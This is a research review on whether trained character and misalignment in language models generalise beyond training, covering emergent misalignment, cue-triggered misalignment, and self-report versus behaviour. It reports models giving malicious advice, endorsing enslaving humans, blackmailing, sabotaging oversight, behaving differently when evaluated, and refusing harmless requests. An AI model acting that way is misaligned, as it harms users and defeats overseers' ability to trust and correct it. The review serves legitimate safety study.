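Trained character may be hard to carry over to tool use for a general reason. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that the link between a task and a safe way to do it can be more complex than the link between the task and any way to do it. An agent can therefore be able to do a new task without being able to do it safely. Similarly, a car driver who switches to a van can soon drive it, but may take longer to learn where its blind spots are.

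Personality is a simpler case, because a tester only has to detect it in what the model writes. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to take on 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. Each model first learned to prefer a larger model's in-character replies to its own plain ones. It then trained on its own descriptions of its character and on conversations with itself.

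To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that reads a reply and guesses which of the 11 personas wrote it. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of replies labelled sarcastic that really came from the sarcastic model. Recall is the share of the sarcastic model's replies that the classifier labelled sarcastic. F1 is their harmonic mean:

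F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the sarcastic model writes 100 replies, and the classifier labels 80 replies sarcastic, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The average F1 over the personas is 1 for perfect guessing and about 0.09 for random guessing among 11.

The trained personas held up well under pressure in chat. When Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves, the fine-tuned models stayed in character more reliably than models that had only been instructed to play the persona. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual helpful manner, and the trained model then responded to the prompt "Tell me more". F1 for these responses was between 0.86 and 0.95, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had completed only the first stage of training.

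A later experiment tested ten of these personas as agents. Each model received a long set of instructions, a list of tools and a task, and worked through several steps until it sent an email. The same classifier was then applied to the body of the email. F1 for the three models was between 0.86 and 0.94 on ordinary chat replies, but between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails. Models without character training scored close to chance, so the personas had partly persisted, but the loss was large and varied considerably between personas.

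The emails differed from the chat replies in format, and the model wrote them while working as an agent. A follow-up separated these two differences by removing the tools and agent instructions and having the model draft the email in a chat. The model scored somewhat lower than it did in ordinary chat replies, so the new format accounted for some of the loss, but tool use accounted for most of it. The same models had resisted direct instructions to drop their characters, so the steps in the table at the start do not follow a single order of difficulty.

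Another problem is that the classifier was trained on chat replies, so it might miss sarcasm in an email that a person would notice. The follow-up makes this less of a worry, because a classifier that could not identify personas in emails at all would have done just as badly on the email drafts written in a chat. But an agent's emails may be shorter or more formal than those drafts, and so harder for the classifier. Human readers could check this by guessing the personas from a sample of both.

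A lower score also doesn't always indicate a failure of character. A funny person may write a plain email to arrange a delivery, and a model that put jokes in every message would be following a rigid rule. Personas such as sarcastic and poetic are mostly matters of style, which sensible people adjust to the occasion. The test would be a better measure of a trait if the task called for that trait. For example, a loving assistant might have to tell an employee that his job is ending, and readers could judge whether the email addressed what he would need to know next.

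## What does a model that learned only the narrow rule look like?

A doctor can check a blood test by trying it on people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. Tests for traits rarely get this kind of check. Nobody can establish independently what a child has learned, or raise a second child who is identical except that she learned only to lend pencils to one boy. Researchers can come close with language models. They can teach two copies of a model the same behaviour, but force one copy to learn it only in the trained subject. A test that detects a broad disposition should then give different results for the two copies.

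### From insecure code to bad medical advice

Researchers have built such copies to study emergent misalignment. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. Copies trained on secure code did not give such answers. Experts surveyed before publication did not predict the result.

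OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the same effect after training on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to get money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when OpenAI trained with rewards instead of examples. OpenAI proposes predicting such results by asking what sort of person would excel at the trained task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

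Insecure code was a poor basis for further experiments, because the best open model trained on it gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time.

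### Forcing a model to stay narrow

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) then set out to train a model that learned only the narrow rule, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice in about 60% of its medical answers and gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

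When the researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even if only a sixth of the examples were bad. To remove the general misalignment completely, they had to dilute the bad medical advice one to twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had barely learned the narrow rule either. A score of zero for misalignment on general questions is therefore informative only alongside a score for the trained behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing emergent misalignment, grades the two separately for this reason.

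What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. For each medical question, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o write a parallel question in another field, such as finance, with good and bad answers. During training, they penalised the model if its predictions on this other text moved away from the original model's. They measured the movement with KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, for the next word *w*:

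KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × ln(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*))

The sum runs over every possible next word. Suppose the original model gives "save" a probability of 90% and "gamble" 10%. If the fine-tuned model gives them 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.01. If it gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37. Small changes cost little and large ones cost much more. Training then minimises

loss on bad medical answers + *λ* × KL divergence on other subjects

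where the loss is lower when the model gives the trained answers a higher probability, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Some models trained with a weaker penalty also scored 0% on the general questions but had learned the general misalignment in a suppressed form. The misalignment appeared when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. Models trained with the stronger penalty passed this check, and the researchers used them as the narrow comparison.

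Even so, "narrow" may be too strong a word for them. The general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, contain no medical cue, so a model that had learned a malicious persona but showed it only in medical conversations would also score zero. One could check by asking a question that has a medical setting but doesn't call for medical advice, such as how the model would treat the staff if it ran a hospital. A nasty answer would suggest the persona, because a model that had learned only a narrow rule about treatments should answer normally.

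### Why ordinary training ends up general

The narrow and broad models both give bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues compared their efficiency and stability to investigate why ordinary training produces the broad one.

Efficiency is how low a loss the model reaches for a given size of change. Fine-tuning in these experiments left the original weights unchanged and added a small set of new numbers. In the simplest version, this was a single list of numbers added to the activations at one layer. The researchers scaled the additions and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. Even with each solution at its own best size, the general one had the lower loss, and it usually needed a smaller change to reach that loss.

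Stability is how well the solution survives damage. The researchers replaced the learned numbers *x* with

*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) × *x* + *ε* × *y*

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*, and *ε* sets how much of it to mix in. At every level of noise, the narrow solution's loss increased more.

They also took a model that had already learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and continued training on the same medical data. The model became generally misaligned.

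| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Loss on the medical training data | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of noise on that loss | Smaller increase | Larger increase |
| If training continues with the other objective | Eventually becomes narrow | Becomes general |

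Each model in the last row moves towards whatever the new objective favours, so the row is less one-sided than it may seem. But training on more of the same medical examples was enough on its own to move the narrow model towards general misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They hoped some runs would learn the advice equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no clear case. Across most of their other models and datasets, lower loss on the training data went with more misalignment elsewhere. These results support the idea that ordinary training tends towards the general solution, although the team varied the schedule for only one model and one dataset. The fine-tuning method may matter more than the schedule. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing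 a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that in one open model, the method determines whether narrow training activates a general misaligned persona.

A tester cannot use efficiency and stability to classify a single unknown model, because both are comparisons. Without the matching copy, the tester can't tell whether a given loss is high or low. The two measures are more useful for setting expectations. Before 2025, most people would have guessed that a model trained only on bad medical advice had learned something about medicine. For this kind of data, the better first guess now is that the model learned the broader lesson.

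#### A hypothesis about the cost of a gate

A possible reason for the general model's lower loss is that a narrow rule has to include a gate, "if the question is medical", and the model is never quite certain that the condition holds. The loss on an answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the trained answer. Suppose a model that gives bad advice everywhere assigns the trained answer a probability of 0.90. A gated model does the same when the question is medical, but assigns the bad answer only 0.01 otherwise. If it is 95% sure that the question is medical, it blends the two:

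0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.86

| | Probability of the trained answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Gate, 95% sure | 0.86 | 0.156 |
| Gate, 99.9% sure | 0.90 | 0.106 |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the loss would be higher if the gate failed outright. If it stayed completely shut on one medical question in twenty, the average loss would be 0.330. Each such failure has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so even a few account for most of the average.

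Language models are very good at recognising medical questions. This is an obvious objection to the hypothesis because, as the last row of the table shows, a nearly certain model would lose almost nothing by having a gate. The hypothesis therefore depends on a reasonable number of doubtful cases, such as a question about jaw pain that could be medical or dental. If it is right, the narrow model's extra loss should be concentrated on those questions, which researchers could check.

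A gate might be inefficient, but that also does not explain why a model that learns to give bad advice starts expressing opinions about enslaving humanity. Soligo and colleagues leave open why models form such a broad concept of misalignment in their original training. One guess is that in the text models learn from, people who are cruel on one subject are usually cruel on others, so a single concept predicts both.

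### What does the general model learn?

The broad rule "answer wrongly" and a malicious character would both produce bad advice outside medicine. A comparison by Su and colleagues, whose character training was discussed earlier, helps to separate them. They trained models on two sets of answers to the same users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One set was simply incorrect. GPT-5 wrote the other under an instruction to be evil, with overt malice and a focus on causing suffering.

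Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. By this standard, the models trained on evil answers were much more misaligned than those trained on incorrect answers, which scored close to zero. Training on incorrect answers lowered accuracy in every group of subjects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, but training on evil answers hardly changed it.

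A model that had learned to answer wrongly should do worse on MMLU, whereas a malicious character has no reason to get chemistry questions wrong. So the results fit a broad rule in one case and something more like a trait in the other. But general damage from training on false statements would also lower MMLU scores. A rule of answering wrongly should make the model choose wrong options more often than chance, while damage alone should move it towards guessing.

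The near-zero result for incorrect advice is harder to reconcile with other work, since OpenAI found broad misalignment after training on the same kind of data. Su and colleagues used smaller models and a stricter definition, under which bad career advice counts as misaligned only if it is also malicious, illegal or plainly unethical. Their evil examples covered a narrow subject, but every one was openly malicious, so the model had less to infer about the character behind the answers than a model trained only on subtly bad medical advice. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models carry an explicit character over to other subjects, but weaker evidence about how training on subtly wrong advice leads to broad misalignment.

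Another possibility is that fine-tuning adds no malice and only removes restraint. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* informally describes this as the training having broken the model's superego. If so, the fine-tuned model should resemble the network as it was before assistant training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question. On their larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores correlated at about 0.30 on average, but in most comparisons the typical scores differed. Lost restraint may therefore be part of the explanation, but a correlation that weak leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained.

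### Broad behaviour behind a narrow cue

Emergent misalignment is stronger on some questions than others. In the original work, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the questions looked more like coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on fish recipes, and it misbehaved only when a question mentioned the sea. They showed that ordinary safety measures can remove general misalignment but leave misalignment that a cue triggers.

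In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the training examples were insecure code. These answers were as varied and extreme as in ordinary emergent misalignment, so the model had learned a broad disposition gated by context rather than a narrow rule about Python.

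Further training can remove most of the behavior that such a cue triggers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good chats, the rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

They also revisited a control from the original study, in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Models trained on this data had seemed fine, but when questions came with a similar note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. A control model that seems to have learned nothing broad may therefore have learned a trait that appears only when prompts resemble its training data.

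A model can learn to misbehave mostly when a cue is present, even if its training includes no examples of good behavior. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models only on harmful answers. Every training question ended with an instruction to put the response between a start tag and an end tag. When the instruction was missing, the models mostly behaved well.

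| Training subject | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0–1% | 12–23% |
| Extreme sports | 1–3% | 9–26% |
| Finance | 6–16% | 21–40% |

This seems odd because the narrow medical model needed a strong penalty to stay narrow, even though its training questions also shared a cue, their medical subject. The difference may be that the tags were identical every time and impossible to miss, whereas medical questions vary and overlap with other subjects. If a gate is hard to learn only when the cue is unclear, an unmistakable cue should make it easy. That would explain why training could attach the behaviour to the tags, though not why it did so when a general solution would have fitted the data equally well.

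Saxena argues that the models respond to the instruction's meaning and not its exact wording, because paraphrases also triggered misaligned answers. In one model, the rate of misaligned answers was 21.8% with the original instruction and 11.2% and 10.0% with two paraphrases. But both paraphrases still named the tags, so a model reacting to those words alone would give similar results. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to answer as Hitler when instructed to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. Some of these models later called themselves Hitler even when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character, which the instruction's meaning cannot explain.

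Ordinary training can create cues of this kind by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched released models for normal behaviour in the wrong context. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Something about the form of the question had apparently triggered the habit of correcting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Rewording the prompts reduced the failure rates only slightly, so these were not one-off mistakes. Murray and colleagues traced several such failures in an open model to particular patterns in its public training data.

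Rewards can also select between behaviours that a model already has. In *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, researchers first trained a model on examples to give it several ways of answering. They then gave it identical questions under two formatting tags and rewarded it under only one. Performance under the other tag fell to zero. A tester who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the model could not do the task.

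#### A gate with soft edges

A learned behaviour can weaken gradually outside its training context instead of switching off completely. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's activations to measure how similar 822 ordinary prompts were to the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further from that data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the behaviour seems to fade with distance rather than appear equally everywhere.

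The correlation is weaker across single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts, as it did between individual cases when Epstein averaged children's behaviour. If that variation is random, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across groups of 20.

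They also argue that emergent misalignment is different from an evil persona, because models merely instructed to be evil showed no such fading on average. But the results varied widely across the four models. In one, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the two looked the same. The results of rewriting the training data also fit only partly. Rewriting medical advice as computer code made it cause less misalignment, as expected if the code was further from the test questions. But rewriting insecure code as advice also reduced the effect, when moving it closer to the questions should have increased it.

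### How scoring can overstate breadth

Most of these percentages come from a similar procedure. Researchers ask the model each of eight open-ended questions many times, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as emergently misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Critics argue that this definition includes too many answers.

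One of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. A model trained to give risky financial advice will probably give some, and the answer will count as evidence of broad misalignment even though the model is doing what it was trained to do. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore also requires the answer to fall outside the trained subject. Turner and colleagues had checked for this problem and found that 90% of the misaligned answers from their model trained on extreme sports were not about sport. Financial answers were more common, especially in smaller models, and the researchers acknowledged that the standard score does not measure breadth directly.

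A commenter on Turner and colleagues' work objected that going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is still moving between kinds of advice, and that the spread from code to advice had been much weaker in open models. The commenter added that the original GPT-4o result of 20% came from selected questions. On a set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7%, about the same as for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. Turner and colleagues replied that going from advising the wrong vitamin to advising a pyramid scheme or the murder of a husband is a large change of subject. They cited OpenAI's work as a better example of wider spread, because training a model to cheat on tasks also made it more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

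Both sides have a point because they are testing different alternatives. Recommending a pyramid scheme is good evidence against a rule about medicine, but poor evidence against the broad rule "give harmful advice". Sabotage is better evidence against that rule because it isn't advice.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the scorer. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, three language models scored the same answers from a model trained on risky financial advice. GPT-4o rated 9.85% of the answers as misaligned, an open model from OpenAI 5.75% and a small Llama model 0.50%. The paper doesn't identify which score is right, and its hand-checked sample came from a single person. But a roughly twentyfold difference on the same text makes it risky to compare percentages between papers. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between their scorer and human ratings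 of 200 answers.

Some apparent changes in character may come from the form of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the effect of the harmful training, and the model then resisted a second round of it. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and harmful training worked again. OpenAI had also reported a quick recovery, in which 120 examples of secure code returned a misaligned GPT-4o to 0% misalignment. Rao and colleagues did not test that case, but matching the lengths would be a sensible check.

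None of these critics has shown that the effect is absent. Rao and colleagues reproduced it, and *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* states that it is not a refutation. The original study also scored its controls the same way, so a generally harsh scorer would have raised their rates too. The errors mostly affect estimates of how common and how broad the misalignment is, but breadth is what distinguishes a trait from a narrow rule.

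A table would be better than a single percentage score. It would have a row for each training subject and a column for each kind of test, such as finance, medicine, deception and the pursuit of power. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* proposes such a table with a control row. Another useful row for each subject would be a deliberately narrow model, such as one trained to give bad financial advice and penalised for changing anywhere else. If that model still scored 5% on the general questions, the 5% would be an estimate of how much the scoring counts narrow behaviour as broad.

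## Can self-report show what a child or a model has learned?

Self-report is a child's or a model's description of its own character, given in a questionnaire, an interview or free text. Collecting it takes much less work than building a deliberately narrow copy, which researchers can do for a small model but not for a child.

Self-reports count as evidence only if they are fairly stable, so that asking again tomorrow gives much the same answers, and if they predict behaviour better than a stranger's guess would. A stranger could guess that the girl who lends pencils shares more with friends than with children she doesn't know, since most six-year-olds do. If she says the same about herself, she is right, but we have learned nothing about her in particular.

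### Puppet interviews

Psychologists long thought that children under six were too young to describe themselves, and leading questions easily sway them. The Berkeley Puppet Interview is designed to avoid swaying them. As *Evidence for decreased maladaptive guilt following PCIT-ED for depression* explains, one puppet says it is a happy child, another says it isn't, and the interviewer then asks the child an open question. According to *Are fearful boys at higher risk for anxiety?*, the interview suits children aged four to eight.

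*Behavioral observation of prosocial behavior and social initiative* measured the reliability of its interview by how well a child's answers to similar questions agreed. Reliability was 0.72 for problems such as aggression and 0.73 for problems such as anxiety. Adults often disagree with what children say about themselves, but the adults aren't always right. For example, young children can report accurately on bad dreams that a parent may never hear about.

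One kind of self-report measures children's "moral self", meaning what they believe about their own kindness. In *Why be moral?*, children watched 23 short videos of two puppets with opposite preferences, such as liking or not liking to be kind, and chose between them. For ten of the videos, the interviewer also asked why.

Sticker, Christner and colleagues interviewed 127 children aged four to six for *The moral self-concept in preschool children* and observed them helping, sharing and comforting. The children's view of their own kindness was independent of their view of themselves in other areas, such as physical ability. This is encouraging, because a child who always chose the more impressive puppet would score high in every area.

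The link between the moral self and conduct is modest. In 2016 Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer pooled 111 studies, mostly of people older than these children, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. Different honesty tests in the Character Education Inquiry were about as weakly correlated with each other. Kochanska's evidence that a moral self guides young children's conduct was limited to prohibitions and to boys.

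Children's self-reports may agree more closely with teachers' ratings as the children get older. PsyPost's *Moral self-concept in kindergarten predicts better social skills in early school years* describes a two-year study in which children's moral self-concept was weakly related to teachers' ratings of their social and emotional skills in kindergarten, but more clearly related after they started school. Perhaps the children had come to know themselves better. They may also have heard more from teachers about what they were like, in which case some of the agreement comes from children repeating their teachers' opinions.

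### Flattering answers

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Most children can tell which puppet an adult would prefer. If every child exaggerated by the same amount, their ranking would not change and the answers could still predict behaviour. The answers become less useful for predicting it when some children exaggerate more than others, or when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

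Suppose 95% of a class choose the kind puppet. Even if the other 5% were the least kind children in the class, the correlation between this question and a bell-curved measure of kindness would be only 0.47. If the question split the class in half, the correlation could reach 0.80. Questionnaire designers therefore do better to offer two answers that sound about equally good, such as helping one person a lot or helping many people a little.

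Assistant training rewards models for sounding helpful and honest, which is an extra reason their self-reports may be too favourable. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) states that leading models can also recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their answers accordingly.

### "The Personality Illusion"

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models act as they describe themselves. It uses two questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control and the pursuit of goals.

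Han and colleagues first compared six small models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After training, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less on five of the six traits.

To see whether the answers predicted behaviour, they gave 12 assistant models, six small and six large, tasks adapted from psychology.

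| Behaviour | Task | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards win points and bad ones lose them | More cards turned |
| Social bias | Match names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | A lopsided match |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions, some about invented things, and rate confidence twice | Whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether the two ratings agreed |
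| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then see it again with a user's opposite opinion | Changing the answer |

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, though this is more than the roughly 5% expected if the answers were unrelated to behaviour. Something probably connected the two, such as an opening instruction that shifted both. Of the significant associations, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the trait names did not help identify the connection.

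Larger models did better, but only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance. The direction was as expected in 82% of cases for that model, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models.

Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, across 27 combinations of opening instruction, randomness setting and repeat run, to test whether it behaves more agreeably under the settings in which it calls itself more agreeable. A model with a perfectly stable character would have almost no variation to correlate, so this is an odd way to look for a lasting trait.

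They also told models to be agreeable. A logistic regression that tries to detect, from a model's answers or behaviour, whether it had received this instruction gives coefficients of 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. With a coefficient *β*, a rise of one standard deviation in the measure multiplies the odds that the model had received the instruction by *e*^*β*. The odds rise about 52-fold for self-reported agreeableness and by 3% for sycophancy, which is indistinguishable from no change.

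However, with one of the three wordings of the instruction, the coefficient for sycophancy reached 0.32, which raises the odds by 38%. Also, an agreeable person need not abandon a moral judgement because somebody disagrees. The result shows how easily an instruction can change a questionnaire score, but a test of kindness or patience would have been a fairer check on whether the instruction also changed behaviour.

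### Newer models and more specific questions

As Mischel pointed out, broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. People look much more consistent in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024). Their self-descriptions correlated at 0.78 with their choices in matched scenarios, compared with 0.22 for five models, but those choices were also answers on a questionnaire.

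In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 mostly newer models more specific questions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about how well intentions predict behaviour in people. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 on the same three tasks.

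But a model can reread its earlier answers within a conversation, and may simply act to match them. Kocielnik and colleagues tested for this by asking the questions in one conversation and setting the task in another. The last column shows how closely the model's behaviour with separate conversations matched its behaviour with a single conversation.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
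|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared. The models described themselves fairly consistently in both arrangements (0.59), but how sycophantic they were depended on whether the questionnaire came first, so asking had changed the behaviour. For social bias, the link was stable but reversed, with models more biased under the settings in which they reported a firmer intention not to be. A tester could use such an answer only after measuring the behaviour and finding that the link was reversed.

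Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall across separate conversations. The largest Qwen model, which had done best in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable but did not restore the link in any of the other nine.

Perhaps questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits such as refusing too often and adding disclaimers. The study also compared 25 models with one another, which is closer to testing whether each has its own character. The models' answers were extremely consistent, but their scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with ratings by 151 people who read samples of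 the models' writing.

Self-reported wordiness had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance. The correlation for caution was −0.14, although caution was the quality that human raters measured most reliably. Self-reported responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models and at 0.18 with human ratings. Self-descriptions and AI ratings may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that human readers do not share, so a researcher who checks one against the other could easily be too optimistic about self-report.

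### Can a stranger do as well?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared self-report with a stranger's guess, which none of the studies above did. They used 12 models and nine tests of behaviour, including sycophancy, cheating and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer about law or chemistry when a user objected, and then asked the model to predict those rates.

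| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
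| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The 0.35 correlation for other models' answers is inflated because several answers were averaged, which removes noise, as it did with children's test scores. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so a model's answers predicted its own behaviour only very slightly better than they predicted that of other models.

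Self-report can beat a stranger only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's reliably measurable variation that is its own as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was only about 4% on a test of which school subjects a model finds hard, so self-report had almost nothing to add there. But it was as high as 97% on tests of whether agents follow policies, and self-report did poorly on those too.

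The one reliable effect of asking models about "you" rather than AI in general was to lower the rates they predicted by about 15 percentage points on tests where a high rate is harmful. This is an easily measured form of social desirability bias, and a similar comparison would work with children. An interviewer could ask half of them how often they share and the other half how often children their age share.

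Researchers disagree about whether models have special access to facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage for models' explanations of their own answers. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a second model with the same training data predicted just as well, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports no consistent advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one possible explanation for the positive results, which is that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself.

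### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Kutasov and colleagues also found that wording matters. After training models on documents about Claude's constitution, they got different answers to open-ended questions when they asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think". The difference remained even when later training included good examples of answers in Claude's character, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona.

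Children show a similar gap. When Smith and colleagues tested three- and four-year-olds, those asked how many stickers they should share gave higher numbers than those asked how many they would share. A question about Claude, like a question about what children should do, may test knowledge of a standard. The question about "you" gives better evidence of a disposition, though still not good evidence on its own.

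In these experiments, models whose open-ended answers were closer to the intended character also blackmailed less. However, the models differed mainly in the number and kind of documents they were trained on, and training on more documents could have improved both their answers and their conduct without one reflecting the other. Recall of facts about the constitution also tracked the blackmail scores closely, so even a memory test would have looked like a good measure of character.

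### Dispositions that nobody mentioned

Any assistant will agree that it is helpful, so a more convincing test of self-report is whether a model can describe an unflattering disposition it has just learned from examples that never named the disposition. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to take risks or to write insecure code could sometimes do this. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a model is enough to produce the ability.

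Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used emergent misalignment to test whether models' self-reports match their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct versions of the same data. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

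| | Original models | After the bad data | After the corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harm | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rated harm | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: measured harm | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rated harm | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm was 0.79. The models were not repeating a description from their training, since wrong answers about trivia contain no mention of being evil. Nor were they guessing from general knowledge of AI assistants, because that guess would not have changed between the stages.

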